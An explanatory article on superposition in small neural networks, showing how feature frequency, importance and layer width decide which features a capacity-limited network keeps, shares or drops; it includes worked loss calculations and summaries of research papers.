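# How feature frequency and importance determine what capacity-limited networks represent

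## Features, their frequency and importance, and the limits on a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the function's outputs fit a body of data. The designers fix the number of parameters before training, and the data usually contain far more detail than those parameters can store. The trained network represents some properties of the data clearly and others not at all. Whether it represents a property depends largely on how often the property occurs and how heavily the training procedure penalises errors about it.

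Researchers have studied this selection in small artificial networks, where they can inspect every number, and in language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The shortage of room is clear in language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that these models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), and many more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

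### Hidden layers and features

A network processes its input in stages called layers. The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and each one turns the input into a list of m numbers, where m is fixed and called the layer's width. The list is a point in m-dimensional space, which is why researchers speak of directions in a hidden layer.

A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. The word is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and warned against settling on any of them too early. Their experiments avoid this problem by using synthetic data. The input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number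 is one feature. A value of zero means that the feature is absent from that input, and any other value shows how strongly it is active.

In these small networks each feature has a direction in the hidden layer, written Wᵢ for feature i. The hidden layer adds up the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that large trained networks also represent their features as directions. Arithmetic on word representations supports it. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The hypothesis does not hold everywhere, since Shi and colleagues also report quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

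A feature's direction has a length as well as an orientation, and the length shows whether the network represents the feature at all. For example, a network with a hidden layer of width 2 might give three features the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The inputs (0.5, 0, 0.9) and (0.5, 0, 0) then both produce the hidden values (0.5, 0), so no computation after the hidden layer can distinguish them. The network does not represent the third feature, because a direction of length zero adds nothing to the hidden values.

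Training rarely produces a length of exactly zero, so researchers need a cut-off. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented when its direction is longer than 1/2. The exact cut-off matters little in their networks because the lengths cluster near 0 and 1. A short direction is also nearly useless in a network of this design, which stores and reads each feature along the same direction. This multiplies the feature's value by the length twice, so a direction of length 0.1 returns one hundredth of the original value.

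This is easy to check when the directions can be read directly from the weights. In a language model, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers have to estimate the directions before they can say that a feature is missing.

### Training, frequency and importance

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. In the network of Elhage and colleagues the task is to reproduce the input after squeezing it through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. The output for feature i is the value read back along Wᵢ plus an adjustable constant, the bias, with any negative result replaced by zero. The loss on one input is the sum over all features of

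Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where x′ᵢ is the network's output for feature i. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each of which uses a sample of the data, so as to lower the expected loss: the average over all inputs, with every input counting in proportion to how often it occurs.

Frequency and importance affect this average in different ways. The frequency of a feature, written p, is the probability that it is active on a given input. (Elhage and colleagues use the sparsity S, which is 1 − p.) Frequency needs no explicit term in the loss because the loss is averaged over inputs, and errors on a rare feature arise on few of them. Importance is the weight I in the formula above, which the experimenter chooses and which multiplies the error on a feature whatever its frequency.

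Papers do not always distinguish a feature's frequency from its importance. Liu and colleagues rank features by "frequency or importance" and treat the two as the same, so an "important" feature in their paper is a common one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, separate the two and describe how much a feature matters to the loss as "a mixture of importance and sparsity". The distinction is useful because a rare, heavily weighted feature and a common, lightly weighted one can matter equally to the total loss but still behave differently when they have to share a layer.

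Language models usually train without explicit weights of this kind. Their loss is the cross-entropy, which *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measures in bits. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one that gives it 1/8 has a loss of three. The nearest counterpart to importance is the number of bits by which a piece of knowledge reduces the loss each time it is relevant. This number can vary widely, as the artificial biographies in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) show. A birth date there is one of 67,200 equally likely possibilities, so knowing it reduces the loss by about 16 bits whenever the text states it. Knowing a pronoun with two possibilities reduces the loss by one bit. The analogy is loose because the birth date also takes more bits to store,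 whereas raising the weight I in the synthetic task adds nothing to what the network has to store.

### What it costs to ignore a feature

When a network doesn't represent a feature, its output for that feature is the same on every input. The loss from ignoring the feature is the loss that remains when this constant output is the best one possible, and it can be calculated in a few lines.

Let the feature be active with probability p and, when active, take a value v spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call the constant output c. On a fraction p of inputs the squared error is (v − c)². On the remaining 1 − p the true value is 0 and the squared error is c². The average of v is 1/2 and the average of v² is 1/3, so the expected squared error comes to

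p/3 − pc + c²

This is smallest at c = p/2, which is the feature's average value over all inputs. Putting that back in and multiplying by the importance gives

cost of ignoring the feature = I(p/3 − p²/4)

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) derives the general formula for features of equal importance. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values have mean v̄ and variance σ², the loss is p(v̄² + σ²) − p²v̄², which is the variance of the feature across all inputs. Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 have v̄ = 1/2 and σ² = 1/12.

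If a network ignores a feature that is active on a tenth of inputs and has importance 1, its loss increases by 0.1/3 − 0.01/4, or 0.0308. If it ignores a feature that is active on a hundredth of inputs and has importance 10, its loss increases by 10 × (0.01/3 − 0.0001/4), or 0.0331. The two increases are about the same because the second feature is ten times rarer but ten times as important.

| Frequency p | Importance I | Cost with the best constant output | Cost with an output of zero |
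|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0331 | 0.0333 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |

The small gap between the first two rows comes from the p² term, which arises because a constant output captures a little of a feature that is often active and almost nothing of one that is rarely active. For rare features this term is negligible, so the loss is close to Ip/3, which is proportional to frequency times importance. This approximation fails at high frequencies. The loss peaks at p = 2/3 and then falls, because a feature that is nearly always present is easier to approximate with a constant.

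Trained networks usually don't learn the best constant. Guo and colleagues found that the biases of unrepresented features tend to settle below zero, where the output is zero and training no longer changes the bias. The last column of the table gives the loss in that case, I × p/3, which is equal for the two features in the example. For rare features, outputting zero instead of the best constant makes too little difference to matter, and Liu and colleagues leave it out of their calculation.

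The formula does not include width because, as Guo and colleagues note, the penalty for discarding a feature is the same in a narrow layer as in a wide one. The penalty for keeping the feature does change with width, so the formula gives only one of the two quantities needed to determine whether a feature is worth representing.

### Two limits called capacity

What a network represents also depends on how much room it has. Researchers use "capacity" for several kinds of room, and Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by the name. Besides the distinctions on their list, a limit on a single layer needs to be separated at the outset from a limit on the whole model, because the two are easy to confuse.

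A layer's width limits what the network can carry forward about the current input. A layer of width m has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature must either go unrepresented or overlap with others, an arrangement known as superposition. The amount of information a layer can carry also depends on how finely later layers can distinguish its values. If they can distinguish steps of 0.01 in a coordinate that runs from −1 to 1, the coordinate has 201 distinguishable values and can carry a little under 8 bits.

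Storage capacity is the number of bits about the data that a whole model can hold in its parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so the models could lower the loss only by memorising. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. To calculate how much a model had memorised, the researchers took the total information in the dataset and subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the dataset with the trained model's help. As the datasets grew, the memorised total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, since training may not find the best possible parameter values.

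Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated 2 bits per parameter by counting facts from the artificial biographies. They reached that figure when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training; with 100 appearances, it fell to about 1 bit. Some gap between this estimate and the later one is expected because they count different things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

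The measurements by Morris and colleagues also show that a network can store much more without having wider layers. A model with one layer of width 256 held about 4.15 million bits, while a model with eight layers of the same width held about 27.1 million. The deeper model stored more than six times as much because it had about five times as many parameters.

The storage limit affects large models too. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on roughly 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and the training text is nearly two thousand times that size. Text is repetitive, so it contains less than 7 terabytes of information, but the gap is so large that the model almost certainly has to lose most of the detail.

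The synthetic experiments on features mostly concern width, the number of dimensions in a layer, while the experiments on facts in language models mostly concern storage, the number of bits the model can hold. Enlarging a model usually increases both, but they are different limits, so a result about one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

### Rational neglect

Rational neglect means leaving something out because the capacity it would take up is more useful elsewhere. It resembles rational inattention in economics, a theory in which agents choose what information to take in when information is limited or costly. For a network, "rational" describes how the result of training compares with the other solutions available to a network of the same size, and doesn't imply deliberation.

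Suppose the layer in the example above has a single dimension, which the two features cannot share. If the network outputs the best constant for whichever feature it drops, keeping the rare, important feature leaves a loss of 0.0308, and keeping the common one leaves 0.0331. The network with the lower loss is therefore the one that drops the more frequent feature. If the features could share the dimension, or if one needed less capacity than the other, we would have to compare the reductions in loss per unit of capacity instead of the loss from ignoring each feature.

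Scherlis and colleagues state that comparison as a condition on the best allocation. A feature receives no capacity when even the first small amount would lower the loss by less than a threshold common to all features. Gu and colleagues use the same idea in their theory of language models, where they treat a sufficiently trained model as the best possible learner with a fixed storage capacity. Real training can fall short of this ideal. Both papers define "best" by the training loss, which may give little weight to something people care about a great deal.

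A network of fixed capacity that drops low-value features is a case of rational neglect only if the capacity a dropped feature would have used lowers the expected loss more when used for other features. The feature must also be missing for that reason, rather than because of scarce data, incomplete training or faulty measurement.

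## What a small network keeps, shares and drops

The loss from ignoring a feature must be compared with the loss from keeping it when the hidden layer has no spare dimension. The synthetic network of Elhage and colleagues shows both losses.

### The network step by step

In this network the features are active independently of one another, and active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The feature directions Wᵢ are the columns of a table of weights W, so the sum that forms the hidden layer has a short form:

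h = Wx

To read feature i back, the output layer takes the dot product of h and Wᵢ, which measures how far h points along the feature's direction, and adds the bias bᵢ. The function that then replaces negative results with zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For all features at once:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Writing out a single output shows where the errors come from:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

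The first term is the feature's own value multiplied by the squared length of its direction. The sum that follows is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with Wᵢ. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so an input containing only the first feature, at full strength, also produces a reading of 0.6 for the second. Directions at right angles have a dot product of zero and don't interfere.

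Superposition therefore always involves some interference. A trained network either gives a feature its own dimension, represents it in dimensions shared with other features, or drops it by shrinking its vector to zero.

### Why a linear network keeps only m features

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. Its loss is approximately

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first part is called feature benefit because it falls as the network represents a feature more fully. The second part comes from interference and grows as directions overlap more.

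A layer with one dimension shows how the two parts of the loss trade off. Suppose feature 1 already has a direction of length 1, and the network adds feature 2 along the same line with a small squared length s. The first part of the loss falls by about 2I₂s, but the second part rises by (I₁ + I₂)s because the overlap adds error to both outputs. The change lowers the loss only if 2I₂ is greater than I₁ + I₂, which means feature 2 must be more important than feature 1. In that case, giving feature 2 the whole dimension would lower the loss even more.

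The same reasoning holds with m dimensions, so the linear network keeps the m most important features and drops the others. This is very close to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions along which they vary most. When all features are equally frequent, their frequency doesn't affect which ones the network keeps, because making them all rarer reduces the benefit and the interference in the same proportion.

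### How the ReLU makes sharing possible

The ReLU changes the result because it removes negative interference. Suppose two features share one dimension with weights W = [1, −1], so they point in opposite directions, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call antipodal. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and with zero bias the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden value | Output | Error on each feature |
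|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 and 0 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. It makes errors only when both are active, and each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one in ten thousand.

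Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement for features that are either 0 or 1. The best linear reconstruction from x₁ − x₂ recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the recovered fraction is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

Sharing also works in more dimensions. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each pair of directions then has a negative dot product, so the ReLU again removes the interference when only one feature is active. If all three are active at equal strength, however, their directions cancel and the hidden values are the same as for an empty input. Some arrangements also produce positive interference, which the ReLU does not remove. A slightly negative bias can push small positive readings below zero, but it also weakens the true readings.

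In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved a version of this result for a closely related network. They gave all features equal importance, used values that are symmetric around zero, and replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. A linear network, or one without overlapping directions, can lower the loss at most in proportion to pm. With cubes and overlapping directions, the reduction can grow in proportion to pm³ if there are enough features and they are very rare. Doubling the width then multiplies the possible reduction by about eight instead of two. The advantage shrinks as features become common, because for well-behaved distributions of values the total reduction can't grow faster than m.

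### What happens as features become rarer

In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and a hidden layer of width 5. They set the importance of feature i to 0.7ⁱ, so each feature was 70 per cent as important as the one before it, and the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. Within each network all features had the same frequency, but the researchers varied that frequency between networks.

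When every feature was always active, the network with the ReLU behaved like the linear one. It represented the five most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen, outputting their average values instead. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, in antipodal pairs. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, while the most important ones kept their own. At the lowest frequencies, all the represented features overlapped, and some positive interference and negative biases appeared. Networks with 80 features and a width of 20 went through the same sequence.

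In a smaller case, the network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, it kept two. When each was active on 20 per cent of inputs, it kept four, as two antipodal pairs at right angles. At 10 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The importances were the same throughout, so the network kept more features only because all of them had become rarer.

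Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found the same pattern in a network with 32 features and a width of 8. Each feature was 90 per cent as important as the one before and occurred in 5 per cent of inputs. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important, though nothing in the training procedure specified how many to drop.

Bal also found that a network that has not finished training can look as though it lacks room. With 20 hidden dimensions for 20 features, each feature should have received its own dimension. But when each feature was active on 1 per cent of inputs, about 82 per cent of the features still overlapped after 1,500 training steps. The overlap disappeared after 8,000 steps. Rare features appear in few training samples, so the network learns them slowly.

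### Two features in one dimension

Many features compete at once in these experiments, so it is hard to see why a network drops any particular one. Elhage and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to two features and a single hidden dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied that of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied the frequency of both together. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, had a region for each of the three states of feature 2, with mostly sharp boundaries between them.

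They compared the map with the calculated losses of three fixed settings: W = [1, 0], which drops feature 2; W = [0, 1], which drops feature 1; and W = [1, −1], which shares the dimension. A version of that comparison takes only a few lines.

With W = [1, 0], the network reproduces feature 1 exactly and outputs a constant for feature 2. The loss with the best constant is the cost of ignoring feature 2:

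I₂(p₂/3 − p₂²/4)

With W = [1, −1] and zero bias, the network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens on a fraction p₁p₂ of inputs. Each error equals the smaller of the two values. When two values fall evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is 1/6. The loss from sharing is therefore

(I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6

When both features have frequency p, sharing has the lower loss if (I₁ + I₂)p²/6 is less than I₂(p/3 − p²/4). Multiplying both sides by 12/p and collecting terms gives

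I₂/I₁ > 2p/(4 − 5p)

for frequencies below 0.8. Above that frequency, sharing never beats dropping feature 2. Swapping the two features gives the point at which feature 2 is so important that the network should drop feature 1 instead.

| Frequency p of both features | Sharing beats dropping feature 2 when I₂/I₁ is above | Sharing beats dropping feature 1 when I₂/I₁ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
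| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 198 |

If the features are active on half of all inputs, sharing is worthwhile only when they are about equally important. If they are active on a tenth of inputs, sharing is worthwhile across the full range of importance Elhage and colleagues tested. At a frequency of one in a hundred, even a feature with a hundredth of the other's importance should still be represented. Features are therefore less likely to be dropped when all of them are rare, because the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to its frequency, p, while the harm from collisions is proportional to p².

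As p rises, the range in which sharing is best narrows until it vanishes at p = 4/7, where all three settings have the same loss for equally important features. This threshold depends on how the feature values are distributed. For features that are either 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues found that sharing wins below p = 1/2 if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the best constant instead, the threshold falls to 1/3.

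The formula also explains why sharing began among the less important features in the larger experiment. Suppose three equally frequent features have to fit into two dimensions, so two share one dimension and the third has its own. The loss from the shared pair is (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)p²/6, which is lowest when the pair consists of the two least important features.

This comparison covers only fixed weights, with zero bias in the case of sharing. Training can also settle on weights in between. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without a bias. He found that the best weights can move smoothly from dropping to sharing, which explains a blurred area in the phase diagram. When the features are both common and important, the best weights can also be nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. The network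 then outputs a blend that doesn't distinguish the two features.

This blend has a lower loss than dropping a feature partly because the network has no bias. For two equally important features that are always active, the blend leaves a loss of 0.083. Keeping one feature and outputting zero for the other leaves 0.333, but a network with a bias could output the best constant for the other, which also leaves 0.083. The boundaries therefore depend on details of the network. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the original diagrams and found that they look quite different when another function replaces the ReLU.

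### When one feature is rarer than the others

So far both features have had the same frequency. If the frequencies differ, the condition for sharing instead of dropping feature 2 becomes

I₂/I₁ > 2p₁/(4 − 2p₁ − 3p₂)

The frequency of feature 2 has almost no effect when the features are rare. For example, if both features are active on a tenth of inputs, feature 2 needs an importance of at least 0.057. Making feature 2 a hundred times rarer lowers this threshold only to 0.053, while making feature 1 a hundred times rarer instead lowers it to about 0.0005.

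Feature 2 interferes with feature 1 only when feature 2 is active. If it becomes a hundred times rarer, the benefit of representing it and the number of collisions with feature 1 both fall by a factor of a hundred. Whether feature 2 is worth keeping in this pair therefore depends mainly on its own importance and on how often feature 1 is active.

A feature's own frequency matters much more when features compete for a place. Suppose that three equally important features, A, B and C, have to fit into one dimension that at most two of them can share, and that A is three times as frequent as the others. The formulas above give the following losses, with the best constant for each dropped feature:

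| Arrangement | Loss with frequencies 0.09, 0.03, 0.03 | Loss with frequencies 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share, C dropped | 0.0107 | 0.1675 |
| B and C share, A dropped | 0.0283 | 0.1275 |
| A alone, B and C dropped | 0.0196 | 0.1550 |

When all three features are rare, the best arrangement keeps the most frequent one and drops one of the others. When all three are common, the best arrangement drops the most frequent one. A constant output already approximates a feature that is active on 90 per cent of inputs fairly well, and such a feature would interfere with the one it is paired with almost every time that one appears.

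Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active on 5 per cent of inputs, the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. The researchers then varied the frequency of one feature. The directions of the other four moved away from it as it became more common and towards it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, its vector fell to zero and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions, with the pairs at right angles.

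A feature's own frequency doesn't cancel here, because representing the fifth feature also harms the other four. Without it, they form two pairs that interfere only when both members of a pair are active. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so the four interfere even when only one is active. A negative bias reduces this interference but can't remove it without weakening the true readings. The harm to the four stays the same however rare the fifth feature becomes, while the benefit of representing the fifth shrinks, so below a certain frequency the harm outweighs the benefit.

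The change is abrupt because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where the curves cross. Networks often got stuck in the worse arrangement during training, so the researchers had to train each one several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave every feature a different frequency. He trained networks with five features and two dimensions under four schemes, with eight random starting points for each. The most important features were the most frequent in one scheme and the rarest in another, while a third assigned frequencies at random. The last scheme gave all features equal importance. The networks represented at most four of the five features, and often about three.

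Networks represented the fewest features when the most important ones were also the most frequent, and those features tended to get their own dimensions. When the most important features were the rarest, all the represented features shared dimensions. This fits the calculation for two features, in which sharing a dimension with a frequent and important feature increases the loss most.

When all features were equally important, the networks dropped the most frequent ones, which surprised Jain. Readers of his post suggested that frequent features take up too much room, or that the bias takes over their role. The example with A, B and C supports both suggestions, since a very common feature collides often with others and a constant can replace it with little error. The example would explain Jain's result if his most frequent features were active on a large share of inputs. By the same reasoning,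 the result should reverse when all the features are rare.

### Features that occur together

The calculation for two features assumes that they occur independently, and the result changes if they don't. If they are never active on the same input, they don't interfere with each other, so sharing causes no loss. If they are always active together, the loss from sharing rises from (I₁ + I₂)p²/6 to (I₁ + I₂)p/6. For two equally important features, this is always more than the loss from dropping one of them.

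Elhage and colleagues found that when features occur together, a network can also drop part of the information about each one instead of dropping a whole feature. They trained networks on three pairs of features, in which both members of a pair were always active at the same time but had unrelated values. When the features were active on fewer than about 5 per cent of inputs, the network represented all six. As they became more common, one pair after another collapsed into a single direction, and the network kept the sum of the two values but lost the difference between them.

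*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the width of the hidden layer also affects how a ReLU network arranges correlated features. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged them in the circle that principal component analysis would produce, but with six or more it switched to antipodal pairs. A very narrow layer can therefore behave like a linear one even with a ReLU.

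Importance can also vary with context. A language model might need to detect repetition mainly in comedies and exclamation marks mainly in tragedies, although both are equally common in each. Features that share a dimension interfere with each other even if they matter in different contexts, because the unimportant feature can still be active and distort the reading of the important one. If the context is unrelated to the features' values, the expected loss depends only on each feature's average importance, so the best weights are the same as if importances were fixed at those averages.

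Experiments with 20 features in 10 dimensions are consistent with this argument. Networks in which half of the features mattered in each context arranged their features in the same kind of way as networks with fixed importances. Features from the two groups shared directions only when the experimenter set the unimportant features to zero, so the groups no longer occurred together.

### Other losses, other networks

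Which features a network drops also depends on how the loss treats interference. The blog post *alternative models of superposition* describes a network whose loss counts errors only on active features. A wrong output for an absent feature then adds nothing to the loss, and two dimensions can hold dozens of features instead of five. The post presents this as a tentative result from about 30 hours of work, but the formula for interference would predict it, since most interference between rare features falls on outputs that should be zero.

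What happens to a feature also depends on the network's design. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied networks made up of several smaller networks, called experts, with a router that sends each input to only some of them. Many large language models use this design. With a single expert, there were the same sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share dimensions with others and giving it a dimension of its own. With more experts, the transitions became mostly gradual. Features also shared dimensions less in networks with several experts than in undivided networks with the same total number of hidden dimensions. A network with three experts of width 2 represented 8 of 20 features, while an undivided network of width 6 represented 10.

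Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably occur in larger networks too, but they were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the way features jump between them during training. As one sign that large models keep very rare features, they noted that language models know about people with only a modest public presence. These include several of the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens of the training text.

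## How limited dimensions are divided among features

With two or three features, the lowest-loss arrangement could be found by comparing a handful of candidates. With hundreds of features, there are far too many arrangements to list. Scherlis and colleagues instead treat the layer's dimensions as a budget and ask how to divide it among the features to minimize the loss.

### Measuring a feature's share

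The share that feature i receives is its feature capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. If a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, only its own term remains and its capacity is 1. Overlap with other features makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. When all directions have equal length, two opposite directions have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, three directions 120 degrees apart have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each, and five directions in a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0 by convention.

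In each of these arrangements, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the features occupy. The total can never exceed the width m, which Scherlis and colleagues prove roughly as follows. The dot products Wᵢ·Wⱼ form a square table with one row per feature. Because the directions have only m dimensions, the n rows lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. If each row is rescaled to length 1, the capacity of feature i is the square of entry i in row i. That entry measures how far the row points along coordinate axis i, which is at most the length of the projection of that axis's unit vector onto the subspace. The squares of these projection lengths, added up over all n axes, equal the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities add up to at most m.

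Features' capacities can add up to less than the number of dimensions. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. Together they use 1.47 of the two available dimensions, and the rest is wasted because the directions overlap unnecessarily.

Capacity describes the geometry of feature directions and doesn't directly measure how accurately the network recovers a feature. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout. A nonlinear readout can be much more accurate. For example, two features with equal and opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, but a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly when they are rarely active.

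### The price of capacity

The loss becomes a function of the capacities alone if, for each allocation of capacity, we choose the weights that produce that allocation with the lowest loss. The marginal value of a feature's capacity is the rate at which this loss falls as that capacity increases.

Suppose the marginal value is 9 for feature A and 4 for feature B. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from B to A then lowers the loss by about 0.05, so the current division isn't the best one. The only exceptions are when A already has a whole dimension or B has nothing to give up. At the best division no such move helps, which means that a single number λ separates the features:

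| Capacity of the feature | Marginal value at that capacity |
|---|---|
| 0 | at most λ |
| between 0 and 1 | exactly λ |
| 1 | at least λ |

λ is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit on total capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last bit of capacity reduces the loss at a rate above λ, and gets nothing if even the first bit would reduce it at a rate below λ. All other features receive capacity up to the point where a little more would reduce the loss at a rate of exactly λ. λ is also the rate at which the loss would fall if total capacity grew slightly.

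Other features affect whether the network should drop a given feature only by changing how valuable extra capacity would be elsewhere, at least when each feature's marginal value depends only on its own capacity. A feature can therefore be worth keeping in one layer but not in another, even if its value is the same in both, because the competition for dimensions differs.

Whether features share a dimension depends on how the loss falls as each feature gets more capacity. If returns are diminishing, each increase in capacity lowers the loss by less than the last, so the loss is lower when two equally valuable features get half a dimension each than when one gets all of it. If returns are increasing, the feature with more capacity gains more from the next increase, so the best division gives it the whole dimension. An even split is then the worst division, even though it gives two equally valuable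 features equal marginal values.

### A model with an exact solution

To turn this rule into numbers, Scherlis and colleagues chose a task whose loss they could minimise by hand. The inputs are n independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to output a single number:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ²

Each of the m hidden units squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias. This network performs a calculation on its features, while the ReLU network of the previous section only had to reproduce them. The coefficient vᵢ represents the importance of feature i, but it isn't quite the same as the earlier importance weight I, because the loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to vᵢ². Doubling v is like multiplying I by four.

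A single hidden unit can represent two features with weights 1 and −1, since (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. The network needs the two squares. The last term is interference, which is zero unless both features are active.

The expected loss for the whole network is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which for variables with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of x⁴. It is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where it is equally likely to be +a or −a, has variance pa². For this to be 1, a² must be 1/p, so the kurtosis is pa⁴ = 1/p, or 10 if the feature is active on a tenth of inputs. If the active values are instead uniformly distributed over an interval centered on zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p).

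The definition of capacity turns the interference term into a sum with one part per feature, each depending only on that feature's length and capacity. With the best length for each capacity, feature i contributes

(k − 1)vᵢ² × 2(1 − Cᵢ) / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

to the loss. For a feature with v = 1 this gives:

| Capacity | Loss at k = 2 (p = 1/2) | Loss at k = 3 (p = 1/3) | Loss at k = 11 (p = 1/11) |
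|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 11, the first half of a dimension reduces the loss by 8.33 and the second half by only 1.67, so returns are diminishing. Returns are increasing at k = 2, where the first half reduces the loss by 0.33 and the second by 0.67. The switch between increasing and diminishing returns occurs at k = 3, where both halves reduce the loss equally and equally important features can divide a dimension in any proportion without changing the loss.

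When k is below 3, sharing dimensions never helps. The m features with the highest v each get a dimension, and the rest get none. On-off features therefore share only if they are active on less than a third of inputs. For features whose values are spread evenly around zero, the limit is 60 per cent of inputs.

When k is above 3, the marginal value works out as 2(‖Wᵢ‖²/Cᵢ)². All partly represented features must then have the same ratio of squared length to capacity. If t is this ratio, the price is λ = 2t², and the best capacity is

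Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/t − 2) / (k − 3)

with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1. (Scherlis and colleagues write λ for the ratio t in this formula.) The value of t follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a whole dimension when vᵢ is at least t, and nothing when vᵢ is at most 2t/(k − 1).

### Four features in two dimensions

For k = 11, a width of 2 and four features with importances 4, 1, 1 and 0.2, we can guess that the most important feature gets a whole dimension and the least important gets none. The middle two are equally important, so they would get half a dimension each. Putting Cᵢ = 0.5 and vᵢ = 1 into the formula gives 0.5 = (10/t − 2)/8, so t = 1.67. This confirms the guess, because the largest importance, 4, is above t, and the smallest, 0.2, is below 2t/10 = 0.33.

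| Importance v | Marginal value at capacity 0 | Marginal value at capacity 1 | Capacity received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 32 | 1 |
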